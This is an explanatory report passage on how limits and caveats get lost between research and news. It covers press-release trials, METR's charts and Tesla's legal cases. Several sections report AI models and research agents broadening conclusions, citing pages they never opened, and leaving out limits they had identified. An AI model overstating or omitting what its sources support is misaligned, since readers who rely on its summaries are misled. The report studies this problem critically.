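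When a release included a caveat about cause, 46% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't. For caveats on advice the figures were 47% and 8.5%. The paper's abstract summarises these differences as odds ratios of 9.5 for causal claims and 9.6 for advice. The results section gives 7.6 and 9.5, which fit the percentages better. For causal claims,

$$\frac{0.46/0.54}{0.10/0.90} \approx 7.7$$

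An odds ratio as large as the abstract's 9.5 is easy to misread as "9.5 times as likely," which overstates the finding. A story was about 4.6 times as likely to include the caveat when the release did (46% versus 10%).

Caveats didn't seem to make journalists less likely to cover a press release. Releases with a caveat about cause got coverage 63% of the time, and those without one 47%. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48% and 56%, a difference that could easily be chance. Sumner and colleagues point out that press officers who add caveats may also do other things differently. They also warn that journalists might start to ignore caveats if every release had one.

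News stories also repeat overstatements from press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated an earlier study with releases from 2014 and 2015. When a release overstated a causal claim, 82% of the stories did too, compared with 16% when it didn't. The earlier result for exaggerated advice did not replicate, perhaps because exaggerated advice is hard to define. A press officer who adds "but don't eat too much chocolate", for example, has given new advice without exaggerating anything. Like the original study, the replication found no significant gain in coverage from exaggeration. But it cites a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so exaggeration may increase coverage in some places.

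### A trial with 312 press releases

All of this evidence is correlational. To find out whether changing a press release changes the news, Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). The offices sent in draft releases, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of four groups. They analysed 312 releases.

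In one group (64 releases), the researchers suggested wording that matched the headline and main claim to the evidence. For an observational study, "drinking wine increases cancer risk" would become "drinking wine may increase cancer risk", while a release about an experiment could keep the stronger verb. In another group (79), they inserted an explicit statement, such as that an observational study "does not allow us to conclude" that wine caused the cancer. A further 80 releases received both changes. The remaining 89 were controls and received an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

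Press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion, and many drafts needed none:

| | Match claim to evidence | Add explicit statement |
|---|---|---|
| Releases assigned | 144 | 159 |
| Draft already did it | 55 | 48 |
| Suggestion accepted | 35 | 66 |
| Suggestion not accepted | 24 | 45 |
| No causal claim to change | 30 | – |

Offices accepted about 59% of both kinds of suggestion, but only nine of the 22 about headlines. Many control releases were already cautious. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories and had them coded by people who didn't know which group each release belonged to.

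Because the groups mixed so much, the method of comparison matters a great deal. An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares releases by their assigned group, whether or not the press office followed the suggestion. This keeps the benefit of randomisation, because chance alone decided the groups. An *as-treated* analysis compares releases by their final wording, which is what journalists saw. But press offices chose that wording, so the result is again a correlation.

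| Share of news stories with | As treated: release did it / didn't | Intention to treat: assigned / not assigned |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 60% / 32% | 56% / 52% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 67% / 39% | 62% / 60% |
| A statement about cause | 20% / under 1% | 15% / 10% |

By intention to treat, only the headline effect was statistically significant, and it was small. The five-point difference in explicit statements could have been chance. It is, however, about the size one would expect if the as-treated result were causal. After the press offices had made their choices, 40% of releases in the groups assigned a statement had one, compared with 17% in the others. If including a statement raises its share in the news by 20 points, the expected difference is

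$$0.20 \times (0.40 - 0.17) \approx 0.046$$

or nearly five points. This is only a rough check, since the same sum would put both groups' shares well below the observed 15% and 10%. But it suggests that the trial failed to detect the effect because the groups ended up too similar, and that the null result is poor evidence against caveats.

Neither treatment produced a detectable loss of coverage. As treated, releases with an explicit statement did better than those without, at 66% against 52%.

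The cautious control group may be a sign that research on press releases changes how they are written. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, compared releases from before and after a widely publicised 2014 paper by the same group. The share of releases with causal overstatement fell from 28% to 13%. It had been 19% in 2011, though, so the 2014 figure may have been unusually high. The fall in overstated news, from 30% to 20%, was not statistically significant.

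### In the claim or beside it?

A press officer can express a limit in the main claim itself or in a separate caveat. In the as-treated results for observational studies alone, where the evidence calls for caution, 64% of news stories made a cautious main claim when the release did, but only 20% repeated an explicit caveat. Journalists have to write a main claim and tend to use the one in the release, but they can cut a caveat and still have a complete story.

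The gap between cautious wording and the explicit statement is smaller once the baselines are taken into account. Even when the release made a strong causal claim, 34% of the stories were cautious, so cautious wording in the release was associated with a gain of 30 points. The explicit statement was associated with a gain of about 19 points, from almost zero. A reporter may think of writing "may" unprompted, but hardly any explained why an observational study can't establish a cause unless the release had done so first. That explanation also tells readers more than "may" does.

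In the randomised groups, the two changes seemed to work best together. News headlines matched the evidence 62% of the time when the researchers had suggested both changes, compared with 49% when they had suggested matching wording alone and 52% in the control group. The trial was too small to test such combinations properly, but it provides no evidence that rewording the claim is enough by itself.

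Adding a caveat to an inflated claim does not correct the claim. Sumner and colleagues found that press releases with caveats were about as likely to contain exaggeration as those without. Apple's "Available Now" page also combined an inflated claim with a caveat.

These results may also apply to AI coverage, because the likely mechanism is that busy reporters reuse the wording in front of them, and reporters who cover AI are busy too. Adams and colleagues expected their findings to extend to other kinds of evidence, though they said this remained to be confirmed. The organisations publicising the claims differ more than the reporters do. The press offices in the trial mostly publicised academic research and had agreed to take part, whereas an AI company's communications team is selling a product and can reach customers directly through a launch post or an executive's account on X.

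The AI cases in earlier sections fit the pattern, but they were chosen as examples, so we can't use them to tell how common it is. Reuters described Microsoft's diagnostic system more carefully in 2026 than *Fortune* had in 2025, probably in part because Microsoft had a fairer comparison to report by then. Several articles repeated the conditions AISI stated for its Mythos 5 test, but their headlines left them out.

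In a claim about AI, the equivalent of "may" is usually a more exact noun or verb. "GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems" takes no more words than Kevin Weil's version, and a reporter would have to reword it to make it a claim about new mathematics. The qualifier "listed as open" was also accurate, but easier to drop. The evaluator METR has tried something similar by stating limits in its chart titles.

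### When a chatbot writes the summary

Many people now learn about a paper from a chatbot, which adds another retelling. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025, *Royal Society Open Science*) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It counted conclusions as broad if they dropped the quantities and referred to a whole category, moved from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One paper reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A Llama model described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

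Only 20% of the medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, but 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4o not to introduce inaccuracies, the figure rose to 80%. With the same instruction, DeepSeek's rose from 46% to 87%. The measure is strict, since changing "coffee did not result in" to "coffee does not increase" counts as broadening. Some of the broader statements may well be true, but they still go beyond the text being summarised.

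The odds of a broad conclusion were also 4.85 times higher in summaries by three GPT and DeepSeek models than in summaries of the same articles that experts had written for other doctors. The abstract's phrase, "nearly five times more likely", treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities and so makes the gap sound larger than it was. A later paper on the same problem repeats the phrase.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude, because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions in 40% of its summaries, twice the rate in the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed significance with only 100 abstracts. It is unclear why language models tend to draw broad conclusions. One possible explanation comes from *Generics in science communication* (2026), in which language models rated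 broad scientific conclusions more highly than either laypeople or experts did.

Newer models still overstate their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined research reports that AI agents had written from many documents. A language model scored each conclusion from 1 to 5 for how far it went beyond the cited sources, and flagged scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were flagged, as were 51% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the flags in a sample. They also can't be compared with the 2025 figures, which measured something else.

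Part of the reason is that the agents rarely open the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying on search results for the rest. If Thelwall is right about where authors put their caution, an agent that sees only an abstract or a snippet will often miss it. Singha Roy and colleagues found that giving the models the full documents and instructing them to match their claims to the evidence each helped somewhat. Together, the two changes cut the share of misleading conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

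Sometimes a model can identify a limit and still leave it out of its answer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems about 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. When asked whether the questions had been studied, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. The omission made related papers sound as if they had already settled part of the question. Zyskind then assembled a fixed answer from the model's judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited, which raised the share of answers that clearly reported the question as open from 8% to 95%.

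## What happened when the evaluator METR wrote its results to prevent misreading?

In July 2025 the evaluator METR published a surprising result, four months after many readers had misunderstood an earlier one. Its staff wrote up the new result with that misunderstanding in mind and later explained their choices.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI systems and informs the public about their abilities and risks. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also give it access to their models. METR does not sell AI models, but many of its researchers think AI is advancing quickly and worry that people are unprepared. The first result seemed to support that view and the second to contradict it.

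### Measuring AI in hours of human work

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the *50% time horizon*, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and averages their successful times. A model then attempts the same task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The researchers fit a curve to the results:

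$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β measures how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of completing every five-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the organisation's running measurements, illustrates this with GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on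 the rest.

The horizon also depends heavily on the choice of 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, it is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but the 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes.

### What people took the number to mean

| Common reading | METR's stated limit |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 can work alone for nearly five hours | The hours are a person's, and models are usually several times faster |
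| It can do any kind of task of that length | The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking |
| The estimate is precise | The interval is wide, and the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5 |
| People can hand over any shorter task | Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more |

The second misreading began almost immediately. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the AI critic Gary Marcus accepted that the researchers had not claimed to cover tasks in general, and blamed social media posts for "that unwarranted leap". METR later wrote, in an account of its communication choices, that the paper had discussed the limits at length but that it wished the blog post had been clearer about them.

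In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, published a long clarification for METR. He wrote that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee. He also stressed the error bars, writing that he had no idea where in the middle of the range the true figure for Opus 4.5 lay. METR's habit of quoting horizons to the minute probably contributed to the misreading, since "4 hours 49 minutes" looks like an exact measurement.

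Kwa told *MIT Technology Review* that the hype machine would "strip out all the caveats" whatever METR did. His colleague Sydney Von Arx, whom Thompson quotes in a list of myths about the chart, said people were "reading too much into the graph".

A news story from February 2026 supports them. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) correctly described the chart as a measure of software development, then told readers that "AI is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The chart showed the length of the tasks doubling. Kwa had warned that a doubled horizon doesn't double how much work AI can automate, because the remaining failures tend to be harder to fix. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, added a statistical reason for caution. Tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 are about equally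 hard for AI, so going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and the usual chart draws them the same size.

### A correction smaller than the error bars

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The procedure had penalized steep curves, so every model's success rate appeared to fall more gradually with task length than it really did. For the strongest models, this increased the task length at which the curve reached 50%. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, as METR explained in a post that month.

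Other uncertainties in the estimate are much larger than the 20 per cent error. After the correction, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and wrote that the specific number shouldn't be taken literally (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If METR counts only its private tasks, the estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did so well on a few public ones.

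The method can also give odd results. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have been lower, at nine hours. Its occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks.

METR's results are least certain for the longest tasks. In January METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours. It had timed people on only five of those 31. In May it put a notice on the chart itself saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

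METR's estimate of the trend is more reliable than its estimate for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. A plausible systematic error moved individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa had said that the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, was among the most important things METR's paper estimated. "Horizons on software tasks have been doubling about twice a year" was therefore a much safer headline than any claim about how many hours a particular model could manage.

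### The chart in November 2026

METR's current view, as given in the full title of its latest update, is that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements beyond the original chart. The new set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a report that mentions only the first finding leaves out a large improvement.

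*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The title omits that the success rate is 50% and that the result covers only certain kinds of task, though it continues "but It Still Fails the Judgment Test". Newsroom America's headline also mentioned the weakness in judgment. Both articles say the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, faster than the long-run trend Kwa described.

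METR's early forecast looks too cautious in hindsight. The original trend implied a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. A 40-hour horizon is about two doublings short of that, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in 2027. Cotra had also predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours. Wide error bars make a precise estimate less reliable, but they don't imply that the true horizon is shorter.

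Some critics argue that the measure overstates what AI can do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original paper no model succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which were closer to real work, and argues that this should have been the main result. However, a single success rate depends heavily on how long the chosen tasks are. METR reports that models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

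Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. The gap is good evidence against using METR's chart to predict AI performance on everyday research work, but weaker evidence that the chart is wrong, since METR had never claimed that its tidy tasks represented messy ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own office.

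### The trial METR expected people to misread

The July 2025 result came from a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on projects they already knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude models from early 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

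METR's staff saw an obvious risk that people would conclude AI tools were useless. They considered titling the main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", and there was a good case for it. The evidence for a slowdown was borderline, since the confidence interval nearly reached zero, but the gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured effect was large. That gap also seemed more likely to hold in other settings.

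They rejected this version because it would have played down a result they had measured. The slowdown was awkward for METR, whose time-horizon results seemed to conflict with it, but its staff recognised that their expectations about AI might be wrong, in which case a title based on those expectations would mislead people. They also didn't want to publish the data without a summary, because someone who knew less about the experiment would then write one.

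METR also assumed that many people would see the chart without the article, so it put the study's limits on the chart. The chart's main title was "Early-2025 AI Slows Down Experienced Open-Source Developers". The subtitle gave the number of developers and tasks, the size and complexity of the projects, and how long the developers had worked on them, which averaged five years. METR says it included many of these details because of the reaction to the time horizon paper.

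The title is still broader than the data because it uses the present tense and names a whole category of developers. Peters and Chin-Yee would have counted such wording as a broad conclusion if it had appeared in a chatbot's summary. "AI slowed down 16 experienced developers in early 2025" would have been narrower without being longer.

METR also published a table of conclusions that the trial doesn't support, much like the "paired non-claims" that Li recommends:

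| The trial is not evidence that | METR's reason |
|---|---|
| AI fails to speed up many or most software developers | These developers and projects don't represent most software work |
| AI fails to speed up people in other fields | The trial covered only software development |
| AI won't soon speed up developers in this same setting | Progress is hard to predict and has been substantial |
| Existing AI couldn't speed them up if they used it better | Cursor may not get the best out of a model, and better prompting or extra training might help |

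### From "slows down" to "speeds up"

Some reporters kept part of the limit. Reuters' headline was "AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds", which is arguably more careful than METR's own. The Register's headline began "AI coding tools make developers slower" and did not specify which developers. Neither headline included the date. People later often cited the trial as showing that AI slows programmers in general, which is the first conclusion METR rules out in its table. Omitting the date became more misleading with each new generation of tools.

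METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time per task, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR made the results harder to follow by calling the first figure "a speedup of -18%", which a literal reader could take for a slowdown.

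Both intervals include zero, and METR called the data unreliable. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps three of the four helpful tasks out of the trial, one of the remaining seven benefits, and the measured saving is

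$$\frac{1 \times 0.5}{7} \approx 7\%$$

The real bias could be smaller, since METR thought that only a minority of developers and tasks were affected. Some developers also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR concluded from its conversations with developers that AI was probably speeding them up more than in early 2025, but called the trial "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Some people reported the update as proof of a speed-up. AI may well have been speeding developers up by then, but the trial couldn't prove it because it was missing the developers and tasks that could have settled the question.

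METR wrote in the caption of its new chart that AI from late 2025 "likely accelerated open-source developers", then added that selection effects hid the size of the gain. The caption is accurate, but a qualification at the end of a sentence is easy to cut. The date and the word "experienced" were harder to cut from the 2025 title because they were part of the claim itself.

### Which limits survived?

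METR's staff mostly kept to the limits they had stated for their results. The February update described the earlier result as applying to experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025, although it rounded 19% up to 20%. The staff also publicly corrected their own mistake. When other people went beyond the stated limits, METR could do little except publish more explanations, which mainly reached people already reading its website.

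In the coverage described here, some headlines kept the word "experienced", but neither of the two from that July kept "early 2025". Coverage outside METR's own pages rarely mentioned the time horizon's confidence interval or 50% success rate. The November 2026 coverage was much more likely to include the weakness on judgment, probably because it was a finding in its own right and made the story more interesting.

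Something similar happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Newsroom America called the study "heavily redacted" in the same sentence that reported its main finding, that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Naam also mentioned the redactions, and used them to criticise Anthropic. A reporter has more reason to repeat that a company removed most of the evidence than that an interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

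This handful of reports can't establish whether METR's choice of title made any difference. METR published each result in one version, so nobody knows how the press would have treated the trial under "Developers Overestimate Speedup", or under the paper's neutral title. Comparing the trial with the time horizon doesn't solve this, because the time horizon appealed to people who expect rapid progress and the trial to people who doubt it, and each group had its own reasons to leave out the limits. Researchers have randomised the wording of health press releases, and METR could do the same by sending reporters different versions of its next chart. Even counting which limits were mentioned across all the coverage of both results would help, though it couldn't separate the effect of the title from the effect of the news.

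## Do courts and regulators make companies narrow their claims?

Regulators can fine a company or suspend its licence to sell, so they ought to be more effective than METR, which can't make anyone respect the limits on its charts. Legal pressure has changed the wording of several claims, most visibly Tesla's, but often years after customers first read them. Few of the cases involve the laboratories that build frontier models.

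### What makes a claim unlawful

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so an advertisement can be unlawful even if later tests support the claim.

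A statement is material to investors if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, given everything else that is public. Unlike the FTC, investors who sue for fraud must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was, and that the statement cost them money.

Companies often defend a claim as *puffery*, vague praise that no reasonable person would rely on, such as "the best coffee in town". Courts don't penalise puffery. A figure such as "98% accurate" isn't puffery, because someone can test it. OpenAI's description of Astra as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" is harder to classify, because it sounds like a slogan but researchers compare how well aligned models are.

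Companies also commonly defend a claim by pointing to a disclaimer. Under FTC guidance, a disclaimer can limit a claim but can't correct a false one. For example, a company can limit a claim of "ten hours of battery life" by adding "with the screen dimmed", but a footnote saying "keep dry" contradicts the claim "waterproof" and leaves it false. In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC also said that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Product names are even harder to correct, because people use them in conversation and news stories without a disclaimer.

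### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla's driver-assistance software can steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. But Tesla has sold a version of it as "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, began investigating Tesla in 2021 and filed formal accusations in November 2023.

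The accusations covered marketing that Tesla began in May 2021, mostly on its website. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then, and the DMV says they still can't.

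An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against both names. *FSD false advertising case*, a report from Electrek, an outlet openly hostile to Tesla's marketing, quotes the ruling at length. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had long maintained that "Autopilot" refers to aircraft systems that still need a pilot, and the judge did not find that name unambiguously false. However, the judge found that a reasonable person could conclude that a car on Autopilot doesn't need constant attention, and placed the name in a "long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead.

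Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, which is close to a puffery defence. It also argued that the sentence about trips described its future plans, but the judge rejected this because the sentence was in the present tense. The judge declined to order restitution because the case had not established how much money the advertising had cost anyone.

The DMV adopted these findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the judge's proposed penalty, a 30-day suspension of Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences. It permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

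| Date | Tesla's wording | Legal pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | DMV investigation begins that year |
| After November 2023 | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | Formal accusations |
| By February 2026 | No "Autopilot" in California marketing | Threat of a 30-day dealer suspension |
| October 2026 | "Tesla Assisted Driving" on European websites | Applications for approval in Europe |

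The December order can therefore be credited mainly with the end of "Autopilot". Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" after the accusations but before the hearing. It may also have had commercial reasons for some of the changes. In January 2026 it dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada, and then replaced the $8,000 one-time price of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription.

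The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" still contains the phrase that the judge called false, though it now also includes the correction. Regulators in Europe have had more influence, because Tesla needs their approval before it can offer the system. The Dutch authority approved the system in April 2026 and stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". By October, Tesla was calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American one, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Neither version drives without supervision, so the tighter restrictions on the European version can't explain the difference in names.

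### Tesla's suit against the finding

Tesla complied but also sued. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, it asked a California court to reverse the finding that it was a false advertiser. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV presented no evidence that any California customer was actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that they require supervision.

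The warnings are Tesla's best argument, at least for people who completed a purchase. They do less to inform someone who only heard the name or borrowed the car. Tesla's argument about confusion is weaker. The judge had considered surveys of people who saw the marketing, and Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla's own poll found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. If that is right, Tesla would have to argue that a third is too few, or that partial confusion doesn't matter.

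Tesla also points out that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. Electrek mocks Tesla for arguing, in effect, that it has misled people for too long to be stopped. More charitably, Tesla may mean that a company can reasonably rely on a regulator's silence, but that would be an argument about fairness to Tesla, not about whether the names are accurate.

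The suit is probably still undecided, since the October report on Tesla's European branding reviews the California dispute without mentioning any decision. The DMV's finding appears to stand.

### Why buyers and investors have had less success

Tesla's customers have been trying to change the same wording since 2022. In March 2023 they asked a federal court to stop Tesla from using "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla (2026) says in a quarterly report that the court refused that September and sent four of the five plaintiffs to private arbitration. In August 2025 the court let a limited group of California buyers sue together.

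Their case concerns a narrower and more testable claim, that cars built since October 2016 contained all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On an earnings call in April 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged that millions of these cars can't drive without supervision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Those cars have "Hardware 3", which Tesla installed from early 2019 to early 2023. Musk's admission doesn't establish what Tesla knew when it made the claim.

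On 16 October 2026 an appeals court nevertheless ruled that the Tesla buyers could no longer sue as a group. The judges saw too many individual questions about what each buyer had read before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the claim was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. A regulator can act on a claim published on a website, but buyers who sue as a group have to show that all of them were exposed to it. That makes it difficult for them to sue over a claim that spread mostly by word of mouth, even if many people believed it.

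Shareholders have done no better so far. In October 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit over Musk's statements about self-driving and called the statements mostly "puffery" (Hawkins, 2024, *Tesla wins again as lawsuit challenging Autopilot claims is dismissed*). Fourteen months later the DMV adopted a ruling that one of Tesla's product names was unambiguously false. The two decisions concern different statements under different laws, so they don't contradict each other. A second shareholder suit, over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Tesla's robotaxis, began in Texas in August 2025, and in April 2026 Tesla asked the court to dismiss it.

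The largest sum comes from a case about a crash. In August 2025 a Florida jury awarded $129 million in compensation for a 2019 accident that killed one person and injured another while Autopilot was in use. It put Tesla's share of the blame at 33% and added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owes

$$0.33 \times 129 + 200 \approx \$243 \text{ million}$$

unless its appeal succeeds. Electrek cites the verdict as proof that drivers were misled. But this was a product liability case, and the jury put 67% of the blame on the driver, so it is weak evidence about the names.

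Tesla also states in its quarterly report that, to its knowledge, no government agency "in any ongoing investigation" has concluded that any wrongdoing occurred. The DMV had concluded four months earlier that wrongdoing had occurred, but its investigation was over. Tesla's carefully scoped statement may well be accurate, but an investor who skims it could easily miss the word "ongoing".

### Four claims that regulators checked

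Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts notes for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are the same number. By the rule of three, a company would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to support that figure.

The Texas attorney general alleged in September 2024 that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces settled without paying anything. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a law firm's summary, says the company must clearly explain what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate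 them. The remedy is sensible because a hospital can't interpret "1 per 100,000" without knowing whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or facts, and who decides which errors are severe.

The settlement didn't establish that the number was wrong. Pieces still believes its error rate is accurate, Healthcare Dive reports. The company also told HIPAA Journal that the agreement was solely about the hallucination rate and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented it. Pieces had an obvious interest in saying so, but "likely" and "may have" are tentative, and a reader who sees only that Texas "settled allegations" will probably assume a firmer finding. The agreement lasts five years. Breaking it would count as initial evidence of a violation, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, and National Law Review puts the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation.

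The FTC had firmer evidence against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC said the tool was 53% accurate in independent tests on general-purpose text, and alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The 98% figure may have been roughly true of essays and research papers. If so, this was a simple case of scope creep, in which Workado advertised a result for one kind of text as a result for all text.

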